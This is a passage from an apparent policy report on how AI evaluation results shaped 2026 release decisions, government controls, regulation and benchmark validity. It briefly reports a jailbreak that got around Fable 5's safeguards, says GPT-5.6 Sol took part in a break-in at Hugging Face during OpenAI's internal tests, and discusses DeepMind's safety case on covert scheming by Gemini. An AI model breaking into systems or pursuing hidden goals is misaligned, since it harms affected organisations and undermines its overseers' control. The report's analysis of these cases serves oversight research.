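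If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its finding would weaken the case for the order. It would also mean that either the government's specialists disagreed with the decision or nobody asked them in time. The White House had told CAISI to stop publishing, so the public heard about the finding only from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

It's hard to tell how much the tests contributed to the lifting of the controls. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick, in the letter ending the controls, cited Anthropic's pledge to deal with security risks and its agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised government testers early access, help from some of its technical staff, and computing power for their research. The new classifier may have satisfied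 the officials, or they may have lifted the controls once they had these concessions.

According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any power to require approval. A person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

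### Whether the finding changed the decision

Amazon's finding probably determined when the government acted. Officials knew about the launch and, by Anthropic's account, had let it go ahead. If Amazon had found nothing, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online that week. If the decision is described as one about when to act, this was instrumental use.

The finding explains the severity of the response less well. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan describe, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. It had lost trust in Anthropic after the company added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm at the government's request.

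Political hostility toward Anthropic may have contributed to the export controls, but it can't fully explain them, because the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a release too. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, though Sacks denied that they were connected to the legal fight. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A similar finding about a company on better terms with the administration might have led to a quiet fix.

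Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion would make Anthropic's preferred baseline, existing tools, part of the standard. This is reasonable, but the government would need to accept it before the next dispute, and testers would still have to measure the most ability a jailbreak could unlock.

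### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department eased its restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would initially release GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners approved by the administration. The government had asked for this restriction but not ordered it. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before the launch. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI believed that Sol was better at helping people find and fix software flaws than at attacking systems, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI presumably meant its Critical threshold, since it had rated Sol High.

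OpenAI's own evaluation therefore didn't determine the restriction. Under its own rules, the company could have released Sol widely with the safeguards it required for a High model. It cited uncertainty about how people might combine Sol with other tools as a reason for a phased release, but it also said this kind of government access shouldn't become "the long-term default".

The government may have relied on its own result. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its defences first. If officials concluded from OpenAI's preview that Sol was at that level, and would have let a weaker model go straight to the public, the restriction was instrumental use. In that case, OpenAI and the government could both have been right about Sol, because OpenAI's Critical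 threshold describes a model much more dangerous than Mythos.

But officials might have made the same request about any major new model that month. The government had just forced a rival's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to almost any request. Neither OpenAI nor the government named a test result that prompted the restriction, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

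| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| How it acted | A binding licence requirement | A request |
| Stated concern | A way around the model's safeguards | The model's hacking abilities |
| Company's own judgment | Safe to release with its safeguards | Below the company's threshold |
| Time without general access | 18 days | About two weeks |

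OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July after working closely with the government, according to Forlini (2026). By early August, Sol had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests. The break-in suggests that officials were right to take Sol's abilities seriously, but restricting which customers could use Sol could not have prevented an attack that began inside OpenAI.

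### A review framework that the public can't read

The White House finished the framework required by the June order around the start of August and showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The comment doesn't show what the reviewers found or whether the review changed anything about Astra's release.

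Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration in August to ask what policy governed its limits on access to models. They argued that a proper review process needs a basis in law, so that companies and their customers can understand the rules.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which products companies can release and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress. The White House says some details of its tests are classified. A spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, added that details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going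 to broadcast them to everyone".

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One is the seven-page framework, another is a draft of the executive order, and the other 28 are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

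Those 28 records are some of the best evidence that the review process affects decisions. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing named organisations for access to at least one model more than a month before they finished the framework. The earliest is dated the day before the restricted releases of Sol and Mythos 5. But we can't tell from the list which models were involved, what they scored, or whether a lower score would have led to a wider release.

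The government has good reason to keep its test tasks secret, because companies could train their models on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. Without revealing any tasks, officials could still publish the rules for using the results, including what happens when a model is covered, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Developers would then know what they were being tested for, and outsiders could check whether the government treated rival companies alike.

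### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's subjects include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Under the US AI accord, each company promises to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and both report to an independent board committee, which is responsible for getting problems fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or specify a single way of testing.

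CAISI tests what a model can do, while an auditor under the accord examines whether a company's controls work as intended, so the two inform different decisions. If an audit finds problems, the board should demand that the company fix them, but the accord isn't a law, so the government can't use it to force the company to do so.

Officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met to review compliance by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could use that month to help shape the standards, but a company could also choose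 an auditor first and then write standards that it expects to pass.

### Britain tests without a veto

AISI can't stop a release, but its results can help ministers decide what to warn hospitals or banks about, if companies let it test their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's refusals to allow this, over Claude Mythos 5.1, caused concern inside the British government. Just over two months earlier, Anthropic had promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. The US government had just shown that it could take Anthropic's products off the market, and the British government had no comparable power, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for treating them differently.

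The Fable 5 case also shows how little control Britain has over models it uses. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. According to a member of parliament quoted by Nolan, British hospitals, companies and researchers were using the model until an American order cut them off. Even a reassuring result from AISI could not have kept the model available to them.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

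Under the EU's AI Act, evaluation results can change which rules apply to a company's model. The Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The amount of computing usually determines whether the extra rules apply, but the developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold, partly on the basis of benchmarks and other evaluations.

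Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. One way to show compliance is to follow the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

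Companies that follow the Code's safety chapter decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They give the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release, and they usually bring in outside evaluators. If they find the risk unacceptable, they have committed not to go ahead until they have reduced it. This commitment is stronger than those in many companies' own frameworks, but each company still makes the first judgment about what is acceptable.

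Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

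These powers differ from the American export controls mainly in procedure. When the AI Office asks for access to evaluate a model, it has to give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the company has a right to respond before the Commission fines it. A company in Anthropic's position would therefore have a better chance to argue about the baseline. The process could also take much longer than the one day the Commerce Department needed, which would be a serious disadvantage if a jailbreak gave attackers new abilities. The powers were four months old in early December, so it's too soon to know how readily the Commission will use them.

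### California makes companies' own rules enforceable

California relies mainly on disclosure. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

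California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state cannot block a release because of an evaluation result, but its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework requires a safeguard for models that score above a threshold, and the company releases such a model without it, the test result becomes evidence that the company broke the law. A company also risks a penalty for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

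A $1 million fine is small for a company that earns billions, though a public case could hurt it more by damaging its reputation. The larger problem is that SB 53 enforces whatever the company has written in its framework. If the framework sets a numerical threshold and a fixed response, the attorney general can check whether the company followed it, but the company has many more ways to defend its decision if the framework calls for "holistic judgment" about whether risk is "acceptable." The law therefore makes precise thresholds more useful to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

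## Why so little is known about the effect of evaluations on decisions

Most of what outsiders know about the decisions of 2026 comes from company announcements, official letters and news reports. Few researchers have interviewed people who work with AI evaluations about what they do with the results. Those interviews mostly cover people's work in general, so they can't show why a company released a particular model.

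### What people say they do with results

For an early study, *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States about benchmarks. They approached experts they already knew of, asked them to suggest others, and posted invitations on LinkedIn and X. Eight of the 19 worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviews took place in September 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

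All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on whether a better score was enough to base a decision on. In research, it often was. One team leader said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People who worked on products wanted more evidence, such as trials with real users, because benchmarks seldom resemble what customers do. One software developer had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. A policy researcher needed to know what a model can do in absolute terms, which a ranking doesn't show.

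Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can stop a deployment, but a high score isn't enough to secure one. A sharp drop suggests that something has broken, whereas a model with a high score may still not work in practice. The evidence is stronger for the claim about high scores. The most drastic remark about low scores, that one could be a "hammer blow" to a project, came from a research engineer. On the product side, a research scientist described falling scores that led colleagues to find a mistake, undo a change or work late to swap in another version before release. So low scores may change which version a company launches more often than they cancel the launch, though both are instrumental uses.

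The team also sorted passages from the interviews by topic. Ten passages described a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 described a result that influenced a decision, and two described a result that had no influence. Only three concerned whether to use a model for a particular purpose. These are counts of passages, so one interviewee could have supplied several.

Hardy and colleagues warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent, and that the sample was mostly male and included few people who had decided against using benchmarks. The study covers only benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about how a safety committee treats a red team's findings.

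Later studies have interviewed other groups. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with another 19 people who build products on existing models, including designers, software engineers and data scientists. Their experience is more relevant to choosing and adapting a model than to deciding whether to release one. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues interviewed about a dozen people between February and April 2026, including three who run or lead evaluations for governments. They asked what people were trying to decide when they looked at results. Because the questions were mainly meant to help design a tool for displaying results, the answers are better evidence of what people need than of what they did.

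There is even less evidence about policymakers. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts from companies, nonprofits and government bodies for *Audit Cards*, and concluded that evaluators use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Evaluators use the reports to reproduce tests and improve their own methods, while policymakers, who have less time and technical knowledge, read them only at a high level. This is plausible, but only two of the ten experts made the point about policymakers. One was a policy researcher and the other supported evaluations and the development of standards, so neither was clearly speaking from experience of making policy.

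### What published reports leave out

If interviews are scarce, researchers could try to trace decisions through published reports. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports that developers and outside testers published on leading models between 2023 and 2025. They scored each report 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered nine subjects.

| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
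| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their methods | 1.10 |
| Review and feedback | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| Access, time and computing power | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of testers, and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. Only three reports explained how the people involved were selected or paid, and these mostly discussed people recruited for human baselines, not the testers. No report stated when its findings would be out of date. Official guidance did little to correct these omissions. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two called for reports to describe the testers' access and resources. Even a report with full marks might not show whether a result affected a decision, because none of the nine subjects covers how the findings were used.

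*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, comes closer to that question. Under the standard, a company reports what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model, how long its staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether they disagreed about the results.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used this standard to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. Each report on its own met fewer. For any single test, Google's report at least partly met no more than five of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's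 no more than 11 of 23.

None of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion, so readers can't judge whether a result could have changed a decision. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how results on several tests would combine into a higher risk rating.

Missing explanations can also hide a result that might have mattered. OpenAI tested o3 and the earlier model o1 on an easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which each question has one correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, made the models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI didn't explain how the easier format could affect the comparison, so a reader of its report might conclude that the test gave OpenAI no reason to treat o3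 differently.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but they examined only three reports on one kind of risk. A much larger survey by Ghosh and colleagues, from June 2026, collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record still lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. This probably understates how well benchmarks are documented, because the researchers had detailed descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test OpenAI's GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% complete for the rest. So the low median may largely reflect descriptions missing from the database, some of which may exist elsewhere.

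No record in the database included a link to a test plan registered in advance. Ghosh and colleagues also left out many decisions made during testing, because they included only information that evaluators were likely to publish. A complete entry would help a reader interpret a score, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had acted on that score.

### A safety case with no stated decision

Google DeepMind has published an unusually detailed safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is still unclear whether this argument affected any decision. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

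*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. To find out what it was for, they compared it with the June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its tests, and with the September 2025 version of DeepMind's safety framework. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as exploratory research.

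The documents weren't ideal for settling this. That version of the framework came out about three months after the model card, so it can't show which rules applied when the card appeared. The safety case also covers "internal deployment", so it may have informed a decision about using the model inside Google rather than the decision to release it publicly. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

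The purpose of the safety case matters because the reviewers found serious gaps in it. They considered the test results moderate evidence that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. If DeepMind relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, it relied on a weak argument. If the safety case was only research, outsiders don't know what DeepMind based the decision on.

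Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind's staff may know exactly how they used the safety case. If DeepMind had named the decision the safety case was meant to support, the reviewers would have known its purpose, but not whether it changed anything.

### Why the effect is hard to see

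Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, because a company may know how a result affected a release and choose not to disclose it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point out that key sections of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview remain redacted. They chose this example because they consider the release one of the most open so far. Governments also withhold information, as the United States does with its framework for reviewing models.

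Some of this secrecy protects the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full test transcripts might reveal hazardous information. It describes several levels of disclosure to outside evaluators, from yes-or-no answers about a company's internal tests to complete transcripts. However, a company could disclose that a biology test delayed a release by two weeks without revealing any of the questions.

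Disclosure won't help if nobody wrote down the reasons for a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Amazon's rules, under which testers report any result above a critical threshold to the executive in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders also review a report on safeguards when they decide whether to go ahead. An alarming result should therefore leave a written record, but there may be much less record of a reassuring result, or of a conversation in which an executive decides that a borderline score is acceptable. It's unclear how often AI companies make decisions in such conversations, but hurried testing makes good records less likely. One expert told Staufer and colleagues that in a chaotic situation it is hard even to measure how much time an evaluation takes.

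Even complete records may not show which of several reasons mattered. In the case of the Astra pause, even OpenAI's executives may not know what they would have done after the test result without the break-in at Hugging Face. More transparency would show what they considered, but it couldn't fully answer that question.

Companies also choose which results to publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources, for evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and had got worse on bias and environmental impact. Interviews suggested that developers give these disclosures low priority unless they help to win users or meet a legal requirement.

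If companies treat dangerous-capability tests similarly, the public will hear about delays that make a company look careful, but seldom about bad results that it ignored. Results would then seem to affect decisions more than they do. A company might also hide a delay to avoid worrying its customers and investors, which could bias the known cases in the opposite direction.

The last obstacle is that there are few decisions to compare. Rao had 128 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, and DellaVigna and colleagues had 73 trials in American cities. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and few of those models come close to a threshold. Suppose researchers had perfect records of 20 releases, and companies had delayed three of the four models with alarming results (75%) and four of the other 16 (25%). If results had no effect on delays, chance alone would still produce a gap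 at least this large in the same direction about 10% of the time. The releases would also differ in other ways, such as the company's rules and how close its rivals were.

### Studies that could show more

Researchers could learn more from decision logs, in which staff record a decision as they make it. A useful log would include the options still open, the results each person had seen, and the reasons for the choice. Researchers could then check whether a result arrived in time to affect the decision. If a chief executive approved a launch on Monday and received the test report on Wednesday, the report did not lead to the approval, though it could have led the chief executive to reverse it.

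Companies already produce some of this material. As Ziosi and colleagues note, some European rules require companies to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with deployment. OpenAI promises the same for major releases in its framework. But a company can write such an explanation after the decision and leave out reasons that look bad. A log written at the time of the decision is better evidence, although staff who expect a regulator or a court to read it may also write with that in mind.

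Interviews soon after a release could recover reasons that nobody wrote down. Researchers would question several people separately about the same decision, before they forget the details or settle on a shared account. They could ask the safety team what it told the executives, then ask the executives what they heard, to find where information got lost. Hardy and colleagues asked people about their work in general, which makes it easier to describe good intentions than to explain what happened on a particular day. Interviews about one decision would still depend on honest answers and on companies letting their employees talk. Hardy and colleagues suggest adding surveys or direct observation. A researcher who sat in on a safety committee's meetings would rely less on what people said afterwards.

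A company could also give an outside body a dated copy of its decision rule before testing begins. Researchers could then check whether the company followed the rule and whether it changed the rule after seeing the score. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance what evidence would indicate a substantially higher risk, while staying free to revise their interpretation. This would suit companies that don't want a binding threshold, but a departure from the plan would be harder to interpret, because the company might have ignored the result or learned something new about the test.

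If a company follows a registered rule once, that doesn't prove the result mattered, because the company might have released the model anyway. Scores on both sides of the threshold are much more informative. Suppose the rule allows release below 60%. If the company releases three models that score below that and holds back a fourth that scores 65%, the results are much more likely to be affecting its decisions.

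Researchers could also compare release plans drafted before and after the results arrived. The drafts could show that a company moved the launch date, limited access or added a safeguard, including small changes nobody would think to mention in an interview. The comparison works poorly if staff already knew the preliminary scores when they wrote the first draft, or if something else happened in the meantime, as with Astra.

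A safety committee could reduce both problems by writing down a provisional decision the day before it sees the results. If it changes the decision the next day and nothing else has happened, the results are the likely reason. If it keeps the decision, it may have ignored the results or already expected them. Researchers would need a registered rule or evidence from further releases to tell which.

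## Where evaluations fail to answer the decision-maker's question

A safety committee may have a good reason to keep its decision after seeing evaluation results, because the results may answer a different question from the one it faces. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an AI model summarise patient notes. Its managers want to know whether doctors on its wards can rely on the summaries. They may be unable to learn this from published results, for any of six reasons. The results may measure the wrong thing or ignore the setting in which people work, or there may be no results for the task at all. Results may also miss occasional failures, reflect behaviour that the model shows only in tests, or describe a model that the hospital can no longer buy.

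### A narrow test and a broad claim

The hospital's managers might read that a model has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" and conclude that it can handle medical notes. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), examines such claims using GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right.

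They suggest asking what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. A claim may concern something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. High marks in a standard maths exam are good evidence that a model can replace a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

To judge the match, Salaudeen and colleagues consider five kinds of validity.

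- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: its results agree with an established standard.
- Construct validity: it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests.
- External validity: its results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: it takes account of what happens when people interpret and use the results.

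They then rated three claims that a company might make after a high score on GPQA.

| Claim about the model | Does GPQA support it? | What would strengthen the case |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly | Guidance on how to interpret the score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only in part | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
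| It can reason at graduate level in general | Largely not | Other kinds of reasoning, tasks outside science, and comparison with other reasoning tests |

GPQA is less relevant to the hospital's question than to any of these claims. Its multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. A model summarising notes has to work out what matters, and leaving out an allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one.

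The researchers describe their ratings as subjective, and the ratings show only that GPQA doesn't support the broadest claim, which could still be true. AI systems have since helped make progress on hard open problems in mathematics, which is much better evidence of general reasoning than a GPQA score. The brief also attributes misguided policy decisions to inflated claims, but its main example, that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks when classifying models, shows only that a misread score could affect policy.

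Test-makers sometimes try to prevent such misreadings. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against assuming that results from its new programme predict performance across all real-world applications, because the programme still has few datasets and tasks. But someone condensing a report into a page can easily leave out such a warning. Salaudeen and colleagues would make developers responsible for stating which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone deploys a system in a field such as healthcare.

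### A model alone and a model at work

Even a test on real patient notes would leave out how doctors use the model's summaries. They might check every line, and then an accurate model could still slow them down. Or they might stop reading the notes themselves, and then a rare error could do more harm than a frequent one that everybody watches for.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's first-order effects, such as whether its output is accurate, from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects. To study second-order effects, the paper proposes field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks while researchers record what they do with its answers. It is a position paper with no data of its own, so it explains why such tests might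 help but doesn't show that they improve decisions.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to run such tests on a large scale. Its white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), describes a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which leaders have to guess what abstract scores mean for their own organisations, with little evidence about where the risks and benefits will appear. The paper cites a field study of generative AI at work that found effects no benchmark score would have revealed. Employees juggled several AI tasks at once, took on a wider range of work and had more fragmented days, when their employers might have expected to save time.

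FRAME plans to build a "testing sandbox" and a "metrics hub". In the sandbox, panels of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report where they reworked, ignored or gave up on the output. Automated scripts would run the same tasks without people, so that researchers could compare the two. The hub would turn the records into indicators, such as how often people have to redo the AI's work.

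When the white paper appeared in March 2026, FRAME was still developing this infrastructure and had not settled the formulas for its indicators. The paper's main example, about which transport tasks a company could automate, is hypothetical. Virginia State University's *FRAME* page describes the same plans and lists no trial results. FRAME offers paid trials to organisations, so it has an interest in persuading them that benchmarks aren't enough. It says, however, that sponsors have no control over its methods or what it publishes.

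NIST has tried a similar approach in a pilot that Schwartz and Waters helped to plan. Five organisations submitted seven applications for everyday tasks, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST tested the applications with fixed lists of prompts, with red-teaming, and with people who used them normally. NIST (2025) gives example risk scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst. The last column below averages only the five measures that NIST used for both fixed prompts and normal use.

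| Task | Fixed prompts | Normal use | Normal use, shared measures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Discussing a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The fixed prompts made the travel planner look safer than it was in normal use and the meal planner look much riskier, so a buyer couldn't correct for the lack of real users by adding a safety margin to the scripted score. For the TV application, much of the difference between the scripted and normal-use results comes from what NIST measured, since the difference is smaller on the measures they share.

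The scripts were also very short. The meal script had only eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". A longer and more typical script might have come closer to normal use. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones, with TV spoilers representing private or dangerous information, so the scores provide little evidence of how a system would perform in a hospital. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations, which may lead to trials in more demanding settings.

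### Plenty of tests for what is easy to score

The hospital can find tests of medical knowledge, but a foreign ministry that wants a model to help plan negotiations has much less evidence to use. An exam question has an agreed answer, but nobody can observe how a negotiation would have gone if the ministry had made a different offer. Governments also conceal their aims from one another and keep the best records secret, so a researcher who needs a clear score will usually find it easier to test something else.

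In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) tried to measure the shortage of foreign policy evaluations. They collected 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects from 2018 to April 2026 and searched the titles and abstracts for relevant terms. They examined the 1,370 most promising records with help from language models and checked the important cases by hand. Only 12 papers, or 0.015% of the records, evaluated AI for foreign policy.

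Five of the 12 dealt directly with real-world questions, such as whether models escalate military crises or show bias over disputed territory. The other seven used strategy games, including the board game *Diplomacy*. Games are easy to score because they have fixed rules and a winner. In world politics, the parties can renegotiate the rules, and an agreement that looks like a success may collapse two years later. The reliance on games supports the idea that researchers test what they can score, but secrecy could also explain much of the shortage, and the scan can't separate the two causes.

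The percentage is less informative than the number of papers, because the records cover AI research in general. Running the same search for medicine or law would show whether foreign policy is unusually neglected. Pozniak and Sania also checked 500 records that their search would have excluded and found no relevant papers. This is reassuring, but even if those 500 were a random sample, the result is statistically compatible with up to about 0.6% of the excluded records being relevant, or some 470 of the roughly 78,600 that they didn't examine closely. They searched only public work, and governments may have classified tests.

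Pozniak and Sania recommend testing smaller tasks, such as whether a model cites its evidence accurately when it reviews the wording of an agreement. These tasks are much easier to score than diplomacy. But a ministry might then take a good citation score as a sign that the model gives good diplomatic advice, which is the same mistake as reading too much into a GPQA score.

### Averages that hide failures

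A busy ward might need 20 summaries in a morning. If a model's errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of getting all 20 right when it is right 97% of the time, even though 97% sounds dependable.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) try to measure this kind of reliability. They note that models that have helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, can still fail at tasks that people find simple. Their benchmark has 544 easy questions in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

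In a test of 18 models, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family of related questions. With four tries, each of the five could succeed at least once in every family. Some smaller models did far worse, and the largest gap between a model's rate of succeeding at least once and its rate of succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

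The hospital shouldn't conclude that its summaries would be unreliable 14% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person, so the benchmark probably contains more traps than ordinary work does. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that reads only text might do better. But each question needed only one reply, and a model that carries out a long series of steps has more chances to go wrong.

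Consistency can also change which model looks best. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests whether models can work out from satellite images how land has changed over four decades. On 226 of its questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 87% over three runs and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 84%. But Sonnet was right in all three runs on 183 questions and GPT-6.1 Sol on 184, so Sonnet's lead disappears if the buyer needs the right answer every time. On one set of 25 problems in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in all three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three. The uncertainty ranges for their first-run scores overlapped, so a buyer who saw only those scores might have thought the models equally good.

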